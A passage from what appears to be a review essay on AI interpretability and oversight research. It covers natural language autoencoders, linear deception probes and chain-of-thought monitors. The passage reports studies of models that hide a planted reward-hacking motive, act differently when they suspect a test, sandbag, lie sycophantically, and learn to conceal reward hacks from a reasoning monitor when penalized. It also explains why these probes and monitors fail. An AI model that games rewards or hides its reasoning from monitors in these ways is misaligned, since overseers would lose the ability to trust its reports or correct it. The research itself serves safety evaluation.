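
If an explanation captures something the target uses, changing that part of the explanation should change what the target does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two activations to the target's activation, a technique called steering. When the steering was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though only about half the attempts worked cleanly.

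That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made the model more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The setup was fragile, and the original behavior did not appear reliably in the public version of the model.

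Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change in meaning into a change that affects the target. They test the verbalizer less directly, because replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in a false explanation written by hand might also produce a useful steering direction.

A case from Anthropic's safety testing is more persuasive on that point. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote any of it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. Those examples exist whether or not the explanations are accurate, so finding them was a real test of the idea. But this is a single success chosen for publication, so it is weak evidence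 of how often an NLA suggests a wrong idea.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Developers particularly want to know whether a model believes it is being tested, because it may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. A model can believe this without writing it down, and nobody can look up the true answer to check an explanation against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether the explanations changed too.

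For each transcript, the researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

The researchers first compared how often the explanations suggested that the model suspected a test, during tests and in ordinary use. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote anything about being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1 percent on real conversations with Claude. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of people using Claude to write code, both about designing tests.

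They then steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested, using the difference in activations between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that didn't. On all six tests they tried, steering toward the idea raised the rate and steering away from it lowered the rate. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on every test, though several differences were within noise.

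The main doubt is whether the verbalizer's explanations reflect the target's belief or the verbalizer's own inference. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude and can recognize benchmarks. If an activation shows that the text is a multiple-choice chemistry question, the verbalizer might write "benchmark" even if the target had not identified it as one. Neither comparing tests with real use nor rewriting the prompts can rule this out, because both change the text as well as the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer with a single activation has little material for such inferences, but they call this speculation.

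Steering is better evidence because it changes the activations directly. It shows that the explanations respond when researchers add test awareness to the activations, although the test awareness reported for unsteered transcripts could still come from the verbalizer rather than the activations.

The percentages mean little in absolute terms. If each explanation had an independent 0.5 percent chance of a false alarm, checking 50 per transcript would flag 22 percent of transcripts through false alarms alone. The method can also miss a belief that the model states openly. On a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed less awareness than the model's own writing, and even those right next to an open statement of suspicion did not mention it. The researchers recommend using the rate only to compare conditions, which seems right.

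### Finding a planted motive

The auditing task has a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI agent then questioned the model. The agent succeeded if it discovered the common motive behind the model's odd behavior. The researchers trained the NLA and an SAE on generic text that did not include the invented documents.

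Anthropic reports that agents with no access to the model's training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found an explanation that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, because they usually found the invented documents almost immediately. It also did not help agents find many more of the odd behaviors themselves.

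This result is the paper's strongest evidence that NLAs are useful, because the motive was planted and NLA training did not reward finding it. At least 85 percent of those audits still failed. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued. The revision is reasonable, and it could also have helped agents with an SAE.

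The verbalizer may have mentioned the biases from its own knowledge instead of reading them in the activation, because it began as a copy of the altered Haiku model and its weights contained traces of the invented study. Denamganaï cites research in which other verbalizers often did this. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show which happened. An auditor might not care about the difference, but it matters for any claim that NLAs read activations accurately.

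Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran another test with a planted answer, using models trained to conceal a secret word, as in the game Taboo. They had an NLA describe the difference between each model's activations and those of its original version, which recovered the word for most of the models. Reinforcement learning on such differences improved recovery for models held out of that training, so in this case more optimization did make the descriptions more accurate.

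### Starting from false explanations

In August 2026, two researchers tested how much an NLA depends on its warm start. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, they asked Claude for false statements related to the text. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

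| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 judged explanations of 1,000 new passages, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text. Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE between the two versions, but 99.3 percent of the false-start version's claims were still implausible. In the normal version, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds while FVE rose. A developer who saw only the two final FVE scores would think the NLAs were about equally good.

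Training did remove useless text. In another version, Claude ended every explanation by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. A sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information and uses up some of the explanation's limited space. The same pressure does not remove a false statement that varies with the text, because it can help the reconstructor.

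The researchers offer two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true elements account for most of it. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to write falsehoods, and an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false statements vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn, as with the pigs and cows. Both could be true, but so far only the first has experimental support.

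These results come from one small, older model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used. Even the normal version was far less accurate than the NLA for Opus 4.6, although its FVE was higher (0.70 against 0.61). Anthropic also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so the fall from 21 to 7.6 percent may not carry over to larger models. Denamganaï also notes that nobody had checked Claude's plausibility ratings. But the ratings would have to be very wrong to overturn the main result, because one NLA with a high FVE and mostly false claims is enough to establish it.

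### Recognizing an activation without describing it

Denamganaï measured the same problem in the public Qwen NLA, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human reader. Each explanation's score depended on how close its reconstruction came to the true activation. Across 40 conversations, the right explanation scored higher than explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the right explanation, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original scored higher than these altered versions only 60.2 percent of the time, and the 95 percent interval (47 to 73 percent) includes chance.

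The angles between activations show why. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. A false claim typically increased this error by only 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees.

Denamganaï's test favored the NLA in one way, because the stand-in could compare each explanation with the true activation, which a human reader never sees. But the test also counted the original explanations as true. If many of their details were already false, as the August results suggest, some comparisons were between two false claims, and 60.2 percent may understate how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones.

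Dingeto's audit of a released Qwen NLA reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction, which is a lower bound because the method often missed information known to be present. Details matter more in combination. When another researcher replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a public NLA's explanations, FVE fell by 0.39, compared with 0.10 for rewriting the topics and style. An incorrect detail can still help reconstruction considerably if it is related to the correct one, such as the wrong king from the right dynasty.

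Explanations written by a model that never saw the activation are a useful null baseline. Researchers tested this baseline with public NLAs on about 900 school-level competition math problems. Explanations invented from the problem and the target model's answer reconstructed the activation about as well as the real ones. Some real explanations contained sensible intermediate steps, but the score could not show whether the verbalizer had read those steps from the activation or made them up from a guess at the problem.

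### Rewarding accuracy as well

To make up for a loss that doesn't measure truth, a July 2026 proposal adds a fact-checking score to the training reward. A program finds the names, numbers and similar details in an explanation and calculates what share of them appear in the original text. An explanation that mentions Jake and the number 17 scores 0.5 if only Jake is in the text.

The proposal's author tried this on an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. During 800 further training steps, the fact-checking score on new data rose from 12 to 42 percent, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. The false details apparently hadn't been necessary for good reconstruction. A panel of ten LLM judges, which had no part in the training, preferred the new explanations 84 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning had more than doubled FVE, but the same panel preferred the explanations from after that training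 to those from before it only 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

The judges' preference is a good sign, but the rise from 12 to 42 percent is no longer independent evidence, because the verbalizer is now trained to increase that percentage. A verbalizer could raise its score by mentioning fewer, safer details. The program also checks only whether a name appears, so "Jake is alive" and "Jake is dead" score the same. A new check would have to judge whole claims, preferably with human readers, and measure both the number of true details in an explanation and the share of its details that are true.

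In Dingeto's experiments, two training methods rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. Both raised the rewarded score, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the score counted. The July proposal may fare better because Dingeto rewarded dependence rather than factual accuracy, but it needs the same kind of audit.

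Passing such an audit would show only that an NLA is accurate about the text, which a reader can check without an NLA. People build NLAs to learn what the target believes or intends, and the fact-checking score does not cover claims about either. Training on facts about the text might improve those claims indirectly, or it might teach the verbalizer to use more of its limited space to summarize the input.

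Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. Extra training makes chosen facts easy to read from the target's activations with a probe (a simple classifier), which can then check the explanation. In a 160-million-parameter language model, a new probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.82 without the extra training. Dingeto then edited explanations to state falsehoods while keeping the reconstruction score high. The probe still reached 0.95 on these, while the probe on the model without the extra training fell to 0.51. The method covers only facts that someone chose in advance, so it loses much of the appeal of free-text explanations.

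## Probe accuracy on the data a probe was fitted to

Safety researchers hope to use probes, the simple classifiers behind Dingeto's check on text explanations, to detect when a model is lying or when a user wants help with an attack. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them takes little extra compute. Unlike an autoencoder, a probe needs labeled examples, and it is trained to predict their labels. Papers often report how well it predicts the labels of other examples from the same dataset, which can be much easier than detecting lies in other settings.

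### How a linear probe learns

To train a deception probe, researchers collect texts labeled deceptive (y = 1) or honest (y = 0). They run each text through the model and record the activation x at one layer, often averaging over the tokens of the model's response. Logistic regression, the usual method, turns x into a probability of deception:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, and w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b to lower

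loss = average of [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The first term is small when the probe gives deceptive texts a high probability and honest ones a low one. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit the quirks of individual texts. Training the probe amounts to searching for one direction in activation space that separates the two groups.

Deception datasets are often small. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, made 612 texts from 306 facts and trained on four-fifths of them. Each activation of their model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has more weights than training texts and can usually separate those texts perfectly even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training texts is therefore not evidence that the probe detects deception, so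 researchers report the score on held-out texts.

### What a random split leaves in place

Suppose every deceptive text in a dataset is about finance and every honest one is about cooking. A random split puts both topics in the training and test sets, so a probe that detects only finance classifies every held-out text correctly. The same can happen with wording or prompt format. The probe does equally well on new examples from the dataset, so this isn't overfitting. The dataset's labels are a proxy for deception, and the probe predicts them from something else.

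In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests, using harmless instructions from one dataset and malicious requests from another for each probe. On held-out texts from the same two datasets, accuracy was 98.8 to 100 percent across seven models. On two other collections of malicious requests, the same probes recognized between 0 and 43 percent.

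One probe for Gemma-3-27B flagged about 10 percent of the harmless requests in a new dataset but none of the malicious ones in HarmBench, a standard collection, so a threshold set too high can't fully explain the misses. The probe's malicious training examples came from a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions and its harmless ones were instructions, so it may have learned partly to tell questions from instructions. Question marks had caused a similar flaw in DeepMind's data on harmful intent.

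Wang and colleagues then looked for the cues. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100 percent on the same-dataset test, so that test hardly required activations. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless sentences as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless sentences, accuracy recovered to 83 to 100 percent. Some of the rewrites are odd English, which might confuse any classifier, but that doesn't explain the failure on real malicious requests.

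When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a request was harmful, three of them were right at least 96 percent of the time. The models could recognize harm, but the probes had learned something easier. The linear classifier in DeepMind's harmful-intent test still worked on new datasets, so probes don't always fail this way.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a stricter test for researchers who have several datasets. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they train on every dataset but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite a gap of 8 to 16 AUROC points between this test and ordinary random splits for detectors of malicious prompts. They used the stricter test on 13 datasets to evaluate a simple change, which was to add an instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify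 that message. Average AUROC rose by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking of prompts about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

A test that changes only the topic may not be strict enough. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about other subjects. But all the lies shared a template, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned the template.

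### From one kind of deception to another

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research designed their training data to avoid some of these cues. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), they put the same true statement after two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive, so that only the instruction differed. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe might be fitted only on "The blue whale is the", which could still become true or false.

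They then tested the probe on quite different situations, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as AUROCs above 0.96. These tests were much better evidence than a random split, since neither the situations nor the responses resembled the training data.

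Later tests have been less favorable. Bajwa and Poesio rebuilt the method with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and got an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs of the same kind. The AUROC reached 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples in which, again, only the prompt differs between honest and deceptive versions. But on Roleplaying, where the model plays characters with a reason to lie and the answers themselves differ, the best probe reached 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe. Bajwa and Poesio think model size explains this gap, but they didn't test a larger model.

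A drop like this can mean that the probe learned the wrong cue or that the new dataset is harder. Comparing the probe with one trained on the new kind of data helps distinguish these explanations, and four studies allow that comparison.

Luikham (*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, 2026) trained probes on cases where Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to deceive and tested them on cases where it had a reason to deceive but no instruction to. Testing on uninstructed deception matters because nobody will instruct a deployed model to deceive its developers. Natarajan and colleagues tested the Apollo method on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Yoo and Skapars (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026) trained probes on Roleplaying and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging with Llama-3.1-8B. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness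 Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which Llama-3.3-70B changes its answer to agree with the user.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC when trained on the test kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Instructed deception | Uninstructed deception | 0.918 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Honest and deceptive instructions | Ten deception datasets | 0.689 (average) | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |
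| Llama-3.1-8B | Roleplaying | Insider trading, first set | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Roleplaying | Insider trading, second set | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Roleplaying | Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | True and false statements | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 | Above 0.95 |

The scores in the last column come from splits of a single dataset, so the same kind of cue that inflated Wang and colleagues' results may have inflated them too. They therefore don't measure how well a perfect deception probe would do. Some of the gap may arise because the probe loses those cues rather than because it fails to recognize deception.

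Luikham's drop is the smallest, though the 0.918 comes from the best of the token positions tried. In the reverse direction, a probe trained on uninstructed deception and tested on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on instructed cases to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers classified new instructed cases perfectly. On uninstructed cases, it correctly classified only 16 percent of fabrications and 39 percent of omissions.

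Natarajan and colleagues found that probe performance ranged across datasets from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.984. They trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 percent. They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. But the result would look much the same if each probe had picked up something specific to its own prompt pair. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor.

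They then used 150 examples from three of the datasets to choose the best single probe, which raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset gave 0.797, but they used the test results to pick. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Specialized probes therefore seem to help, but a developer would need to know which kind of deception to expect.

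Probes can recover some of the lost performance without new training examples. Yoo and Skapars split the activations into 100 directions and had a language model judge from examples which ones were likely to matter in other situations. Restricting a Roleplaying probe to those directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the first insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on every kind of lie together worked well on all of them, including sycophantic ones. This shows that one direction can fit all the known kinds, but no kind was left out of training to test whether the probe generalizes.

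### Random labels as a control

A flexible probe can also learn to do a task itself instead of reading an answer the model has already computed. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can do well on these tags only by memorizing them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

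A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have reached much of its accuracy on the real tags by memorizing words. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered that accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6.

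*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random tags is due only to the probe. Activations identify the word, for example, which makes it easy for the probe to apply a memorized list of words and their tags. Selectivity is therefore only a rough measure of how much a probe can memorize.

High selectivity can also come from a misleading dataset, so it doesn't show that the activations encode the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it that way. If all the deceptive texts are questions and all the honest ones are instructions, a probe that detects questions scores 100 percent on the real labels. If the control labels each text at random, the probe scores about 50 percent on new texts, so its selectivity is as high as possible. A word-counting classifier like Wang and colleagues' is a better null baseline for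 this problem. On the Apollo training pairs, a word counter limited to the response could do no better than chance, because the responses are identical.

### Information the model may not use

A probe can detect a property accurately even if the model doesn't use it. Ying and colleagues tested this by steering the model along the directions they had found. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but the general direction, which detected every kind, slightly reduced performance. In Luikham's experiments, a probe at the last token of the prompt barely detected uninstructed deception (AUROC 0.604), yet directions taken from that position worked best for making the model deceive or stop deceiving.

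A probe used as an alarm may still work if it detects a by-product of deception rather than a cause, just as smoke detectors work even though smoke doesn't cause fires. But the by-product could disappear in new situations, or when developers train a model against the probe, while the deception continues. A high AUROC also isn't evidence that removing the detected direction would make the model honest.

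### When deception is rare

Deception datasets often contain about as many deceptive examples as honest ones. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive responses and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of honest ones. On a balanced test, 99 percent of its alarms are right. Now suppose that 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 95, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are right is

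95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 percent.

AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common deception is. A probe may also catch a smaller share of cases. David and Fomin cite a probe for high-stakes situations that caught 43 percent of cases under changed conditions, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At the same rarity, 0.4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

For a probe that catches 95 percent of deceptive examples, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be right. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a probe meets that rate takes roughly 31,500 honest examples with no false alarms. AI Liar has 27 honest examples and Roleplaying has 371. Collecting enough honest examples mainly takes effort, because ordinary conversations are much easier for developers to collect than examples of deception.

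### Testing on realistic traffic

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) designed their tests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* around these problems. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine test sets differ in some way from the training and validation data. For ordinary traffic, they trained on prompts from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another. They also tested on harmless questions about security, long conversations, jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, and prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

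The alarm threshold was chosen to minimize a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the largest weight because attacks are rare and a user with an unrelated request should almost never trigger the alarm.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash asked directly |
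|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe looked usable on short prompts but missed nearly every long attack. It averages its score over all tokens, so a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. The chosen probe scores ten-token windows and takes the highest score. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter prompts, so its success on long ones is a real gain on data unlike its training data. They chose this design partly for its test results, which slightly inflates its scores, but by far too little to explain the difference between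 99 and 3 percent.

Even the chosen probe would be unreliable on its own. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3 percent of the short prompts it flagged would be attacks. It works better as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since used probes informed by this work in Gemini products. Story-like attacks remain a weakness, and the researchers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

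### Deciding what counts as deception

A deception label depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve, which nobody can observe directly, whereas a security expert can judge whether a request asks for an attack by reading it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

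The studies above use substitute labels. In the Apollo training pairs, the label is the instruction in the prompt. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label responses, and Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini for the uninstructed cases. Luikham checked GPT-4.1 Mini's labels by hand on 120 responses and agreed with 85 percent of them for fabrication and 82 percent for omission. Such checks test whether the labeling model noticed a false or missing statement, but not why the tested model made or omitted it.

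A model may make a false statement by reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no idea what Alice will believe. A false statement may also be fiction. In one honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face, as if writing a story. When asked who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

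Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think it may have believed it. Ying and colleagues counted an answer as a sycophantic lie if the model changed it after a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, preferred another option. But a model might reasonably defer to such a user and believe the new answer. If it did, the probe trained on true and false statements correctly detected no lie, and the AUROC of 0.55 partly reflects incorrect labels.

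Researchers can sometimes label deception using a model's written reasoning, since a stated plan to mislead is strong evidence of it. But a probe trained on these labels may only detect text about deceiving, and a model that deceives without writing down its plan would count as honest in the test. Researchers can also train a model to hold a known false belief, but they still have to check that the model believes it.

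Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation to see what the behavior depends on. If a trading model denies receiving an inside tip, researchers could rerun the scene with a manager who already knows about it. A model that still denies the tip is probably following a habit, while one that confesses seems to take account of what the manager knows. This takes careful work for each scenario, and a model that treats the scene as fiction could pass the same test.

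Labels based on records of what an AI agent did are more reliable, but they cover a narrower target. If a coding agent rewrites a failing test and then reports that it fixed the program, the log shows that the report is false, whatever the agent intended. Researchers could train a probe on such false reports and test it on new tasks and tools, using thousands of ordinary sessions to measure false alarms. Smith and colleagues expect much of this behavior to be reflexive, so success would not show that the probe can detect a model that plans to deceive. The probe would still be useful to anyone who relies on the agent's reports.

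## A monitor of written reasoning used as a training penalty

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can look for misconduct in this text as well as in activations. They usually use a monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. In coding tasks, the misconduct is often reward hacking, earning the training reward through an unintended shortcut, such as making a program's tests pass without writing the function they test.

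In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch reward hacking far better than one that sees only its actions and outputs. A weaker model can serve as the monitor, as GPT-4o did for OpenAI's more capable reasoning models. But when they used the monitor's flags as a penalty in training, the model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning.

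Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 percent of them in its reasoning. A monitor that catches every mention raises 180 flags. The developers then penalize flags during training, and the number falls to 70. The agent may now take only 78 shortcuts and still mention 90 percent of them, or it may still take 200 and mention only 35 percent. The flag count can't distinguish these two cases, even when the agent is tested on new tasks.

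Because the developers penalized flags, training directly optimized for the fall to 70. Without the penalty, they would have had less reason to expect the share of mentioned shortcuts to change, and the fall would have been fairly good evidence of better conduct.

### A penalty applied by accident

Google published an example of this in October 2026, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

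The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google counted hacking-related terms in the reasoning. It also checked the solutions for characteristics associated with reward hacking, so it could find hacks that the reasoning didn't mention.

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
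| Solution characteristics associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A team that tracked only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement, while the solutions suggested that conduct had become somewhat worse.

The 61 percent figure refers to the use of hacking terms rather than the number of shortcuts. If the solution characteristics are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The use of hacking terms therefore fell much faster than the number of hacks the model mentioned. The model may have written less about each hack, or it may have used fewer of these terms when it wasn't hacking, for instance when considering a shortcut and rejecting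 it.

In a comparable run where Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26 percent rise in hacking, because reinforcement learning can increase reward hacking without such a penalty and the published comparison covers only what the model wrote.

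The count of unmentioned hacks depends on how well the solution characteristics identify hacking. Some legitimate solutions probably share those characteristics, and Google's method might count them as unmentioned hacks. But a constant number of such mistakes would not make the share of unmentioned hacks triple, so the change over the run is more reliable than either percentage alone.

Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The result supports that policy, but one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

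Leaving the written reasoning out of training does not guarantee that monitoring it will catch misbehavior. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, didn't exist yet. A model with that ability might leave out incriminating reasoning without being trained to.

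### Discarding failures instead of training them away

A misconduct detector is useful only if developers act on what it finds. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes Matt MacDermott's argument that developers should use such a detector to reject models rather than to train them.

A hypothetical laboratory has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10 percent of them work. It also has a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass and 90 percent of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent because a very small change would make a failing misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned.

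One policy is to train a model on a random idea, test it at the end, and discard it if it fails. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are aligned, of which 90 pass, and 900 are misaligned, of which 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. Since 18 percent of models pass, the laboratory has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

The other policy is to penalize models during training for failing the test. A small change is then enough to let a misaligned model pass. If nothing else about the misaligned models improves, nearly every model passes and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10 percent.

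The 50 percent follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10 percent is only a plausible guess about what training would do. The penalty could also turn some misaligned models into aligned ones. Let q be the share of failing misaligned models that it really fixes. There are 810 of these in every 1,000, so if every model now passes, the chance that one is aligned is

(100 + 810q) / 1,000.

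This reaches 50 percent when q is about 0.49. Training against the test would then work as well as discarding failures and take far less work, because the first model would pass. The dispute is therefore mostly about q, which the test can't measure because fixed and unfixed models both pass it.

Discarding failures also achieves little when good ideas are rare and the test is weak. The general rule is

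odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

In the example, a pass raises the odds that an idea works from 1:9 to 1:1, because aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones. If only 1 percent of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, a chance of about 2 percent. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance to 56 percent if their errors were independent. Independence would probably be hard to achieve, since Kohli's nine LLM judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

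### When training ideas fail together

MacDermott's calculation treats each new idea as having an independent 10 percent chance of working. But the ideas come from one research community and mostly apply to similar models, so they may well succeed or fail together.

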